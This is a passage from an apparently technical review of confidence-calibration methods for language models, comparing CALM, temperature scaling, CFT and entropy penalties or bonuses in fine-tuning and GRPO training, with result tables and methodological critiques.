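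| 0.40 | 1.33 | 1.12 | 0.30 |

An entropy objective would keep raising entropy past the level in the middle row. Cao and colleagues' criterion for long texts, that entropy should equal log loss, would stop it there, but calculating log loss requires the correct answers.

CALM relies on its lower level to prevent the overshoot, since log loss rises when a model becomes underconfident. In theory, this constraint is so strong that the upper level could not raise entropy at all. A model that can produce any logits can cancel any scales and shifts, for example by halving its logits when the scales double, so the adjusted probabilities at the lower level's exact optimum would be the same whatever the scales and shifts. CALM's effect must therefore come from limits on what the model can represent, or from stopping before the optimum. Jin and colleagues do not discuss this.

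In practice, where CALM stops also depends on labels, because the researchers chose each model's learning rates to give the lowest ECE among settings that kept accuracy above 80% of its original level.

### Training on general instructions

In the main test, Jin and colleagues trained on Alpaca's instructions and tested on exam questions. They compared CALM with a temperature fitted on Alpaca, with CFT, and with a plain entropy penalty of fixed weight. These are the top-answer ECEs:

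| Model | Untreated | Temperature | CFT | Plain penalty | CALM | Change in accuracy with CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu 3) | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.143 | 0.105 | −2.4 points |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.048 | 0.038 | +0.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.139 | 0.088 | −0.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.210 | 0.082 | −8.2 |

CALM had the lowest ECE for every model except OLMo 2, for which temperature scaling had the lowest. CALM slightly raised OLMo 2's error across all options, from 0.090 to 0.091, although the researchers describe CALM's result as the best for that model.

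The two largest improvements, Mistral's and Llama's, varied most between training runs. When Jin and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, Mistral's ECE averaged 0.149 with a standard deviation of 0.121, and Llama's averaged 0.110 with a standard deviation of 0.085. The ECEs of Vicuna and OLMo 2 hardly varied, but they fell by only about two points, not far above the error that chance alone produces with 2,000 test questions.

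The comparison with temperature scaling also favours CALM, because the temperature was fitted on Alpaca alone, whereas choosing CALM's learning rates by ECE required exam questions with known answers. The researchers may have used the test questions for this, since the scores listed for the chosen settings are identical to the published test scores. Anyone with labelled exam questions could fit the temperature on them instead. As described earlier, this brought all four ECEs below 0.06, lower than CALM's in each case, and the fitting took less than a minute instead of about two hours.

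A variant called Iterate alternates between the two objectives but omits the correction term λ × g_L, which couples the levels. Without this term, accuracy fell to 39.6% for Llama, 31.5% for Vicuna and 25.8% for Mistral, which is close to guessing.

Another variant used a single scale and shift for all tokens instead of separate ones. It changed Mistral little, giving an ECE of 0.314 and keeping accuracy at 59.9%. Jin and colleagues conclude that overconfidence differs between answer letters and needs separate corrections. One run of each version is weak support for this, because results varied so much between Mistral runs.

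### Training on exam questions

CALM did worse when the training examples were exam questions like those in the test:

| Model | Temperature | CFT | Plain penalty | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu 3) | 0.022 | 0.241 | 0.213 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.029 | 0.239 | 0.247 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.059 | 0.237 | 0.236 | 0.086 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.056 | 0.245 | 0.273 | 0.253 |

Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than CALM on all four models, and label smoothing did on every model except Vicuna. CFT had a slightly lower ECE than CALM on Mistral. CALM raised accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points, much less than CFT did.

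For Llama and Mistral, ECE was much higher than after training on Alpaca. This fits the earlier evidence that heavy training on exam questions makes a model overconfident, and the entropy objective apparently could not offset this effect.

### Open-ended questions

Jin and colleagues also ran CALM on the open-ended test described earlier for CFT, training on PopQA and testing on trivia. CALM had the lowest average ECE, 0.067, compared with 0.085 for the untreated models, 0.102 for the plain penalty and 0.111 for CFT with its best settings.

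| Model | Untreated | Plain penalty | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu 3) | 0.051 | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.072 | 0.144 | 0.072 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.074 | 0.111 | 0.037 |

CALM made almost no difference to Llama or OLMo 2, and the plain penalty did better on Vicuna. The test was small, so chance could explain most of the lower figures. The researchers describe training and testing in both directions but report results for only one.

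### Was the plain penalty a fair test?

*Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) proposed the plain entropy penalty for ordinary neural networks, which subtracts entropy, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the log loss. CALM had lower ECE than this penalty in all eight exam comparisons above, and after training on Alpaca, the penalty lowered Mistral's accuracy by 15.6 points. Jin and colleagues conclude that no fixed weight can match CALM and that entropy alone is not enough.

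Their experiment cannot support that, because they tried only two weights, 0.00001 and 0.000001. The entropy of a prediction over Llama's 128,256 tokens is at most 11.8, so even the larger weight could change the loss by no more than about 0.0001. The penalised models had in effect received ordinary fine-tuning. On exam questions, their ECE was 83% of the error rate for Llama, 53% for Vicuna and 78% for OLMo 2, close to the 85%, 55% and 77% after CFT, which has no entropy term.

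Even so, ECE fell for three of the four models after training on Alpaca with this negligible penalty. Some of CALM's improvement in that test may therefore come from the Alpaca training rather than from raising entropy.

Wang, Shi and colleagues tested a weight of 0.1, at least 10,000 times larger, in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier. Their models had also been instruction-tuned already. They applied the penalty only to questions the model already knew, and found that applying it to every question generally gave worse accuracy and calibration. For Llama 3 8B, ECE fell from 0.205 to 0.070 on the small WinoGrande set and from 0.148 to 0.010 on the medium one, but only from 0.095 to 0.077 on BoolQ. ECE was 0.035 to 0.095 on four MMLU subject areas outside the training data, lower than with label smoothing.

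The weight needs careful tuning, however. For a question that the model has memorised, we can calculate the confidence p at which log loss plus the penalty is lowest. If the other tokens share the remaining probability equally, the condition is

weight × p × (logit gap between the answer and any other token) = 1

The table sets this confidence, for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, beside the ECEs that Wang, Shi and colleagues measured:

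| Weight | Best confidence if memorised | ECE, ARC-Challenge | ECE, WinoGrande small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 0.154 | 0.171 |
| 0.075 | 93% | 0.157 | 0.187 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| 0.125 | 65% | 0.159 | 0.063 |

Accuracy was about 81% on ARC-Challenge and 79% on WinoGrande at every weight. The calculation therefore suggests that the models were overconfident at the two lower weights and underconfident at 0.125. This is a guess, because the paper does not give the direction of the errors, but it would explain why ECE fell and then rose again. ECE also varied between runs. On the small WinoGrande set, a weight of 0.1 gave an ECE of 0.070 in the main results and 0.024 here.

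The calculation also shows that raising entropy over the whole vocabulary can leave the model almost certain of one answer letter. At a weight of 0.1, the answer loses 23% of the probability to more than 128,000 other tokens, nearly all of them irrelevant. Wang, Shi and colleagues measure confidence as the top token's probability among all tokens, so by their measure it falls to 77%. Rescaled over the answer letters, it would still be above 99.99%. CALM also maximises entropy over the next token, but its ECE on exam questions uses only the letters, so some of the added entropy may have no effect on calibration.

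This kind of flattening does occur in reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a simple entropy bonus flattened the probabilities at most positions in a response, because the vocabulary is so large and the responses are so long.

### Equal entropy, different calibration

A more fundamental objection, raised earlier for SPL, is that entropy does not depend on which answers are right. This applies to any version of the method. Suppose two models each answer half their questions with a confidence of 0.95 and half with 0.45, dividing the remaining probability equally among the other three options. Both are right 70% of the time. Model A is calibrated, because it is right on 95% of its confident answers and 45% of its unsure ones. Model B has the same entropy but is miscalibrated, because it is right on 70% of each.

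| | Entropy | ECE | Entropy at T = 2 | ECE at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.77 | 0.00 | 1.14 | 0.17 |
| Model B | 0.77 | 0.25 | 1.14 | 0.19 |

An entropy objective cannot distinguish A from B. Flattening their probabilities by the same amount ruins A's calibration and improves B's only a little, because B is underconfident on half its questions. The method therefore works only if the model is overconfident on nearly every question and someone checks its answers to know when to stop. Raising entropy can work because many preference-tuned models are that overconfident.

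### Entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning

Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, often with GRPO. Entropy usually falls sharply during this training. Researchers add entropy bonuses mainly to keep the model trying different solutions, and few of them measure calibration.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested how the entropy bonus affects confidence by training Qwen2.5-Math 7B on mathematics problems with bonus weights of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. Ordinary GRPO raised the probability of both right and wrong responses and narrowed the gap between them. The negative weight, which rewards low entropy, strengthened both effects. The positive weights reduced them, 0.002 more than 0.001.

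This is good evidence that an entropy bonus limits overconfidence during training. The bonus may also preserve some separation between right and wrong answers, which adjusting the temperature afterwards could hardly restore. But the researchers compared average log-probabilities per token and did not calculate ECE, so we don't know how well calibrated any of the models were.

They also tried an adaptive bonus, which increases its own weight whenever entropy falls below the level measured before training. Average accuracy on mathematics was 45.4% with this bonus and 45.0% with ordinary GRPO. On programming problems, which were not in the training data, accuracy was 6.3% with the bonus and 12.4% with ordinary GRPO. The level of entropy before training is the right target for calibration only if the model was already well calibrated and its accuracy has not changed since.

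Past a certain point, raising entropy lowers accuracy on mathematics as well. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) trained Qwen3 8B towards different entropy targets. Average accuracy peaked at 55.4% when the target was 0.4 times the starting entropy, and fell to 53.1% at 1.2 times.

Other researchers improved calibration without an entropy bonus. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO raised Qwen3 8B's average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to over 0.98. Without an entropy term, any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward for correctness, so they are not quite right to argue that the best policy always puts all its probability on a single correct response.

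In their remedy, the model states its confidence after its solution. Training rewards the solution for being correct and the stated confidence for matching how often the model succeeds. Average ECE over five mathematics benchmarks was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model, and accuracy was about the same as with GRPO.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) traces some of the overconfidence to the step in GRPO that divides the rewards in each group of responses by their standard deviation. In its analysis, this step overestimates the benefit of overconfident predictions. Removing the step gave calibrated predictions on tasks with random outcomes.

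*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) focuses on separating right answers from wrong ones. Its method gives more weight to pairs of responses in which the wrong one has the higher confidence. With the entropy bonus set to zero, a 7-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.79 on one set of competition problems, compared with 0.54 after GRPO. They did not measure ECE, but the result shows that a training signal based on correctness can improve this separation, which uniform flattening mostly leaves unchanged.

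A better entropy bonus might depend on where the uncertainty is. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training objectives at two model sizes and found higher entropy per token in failed responses than in successful ones. The difference was clear in 10 of 12 comparisons on the same questions. A bonus on average entropy ignores this difference. The method in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* partly accounts for it by giving the bonus only on problems where at most 20% of the model's sampled answers are correct, but the reported results for that rule cover accuracy, not calibration.
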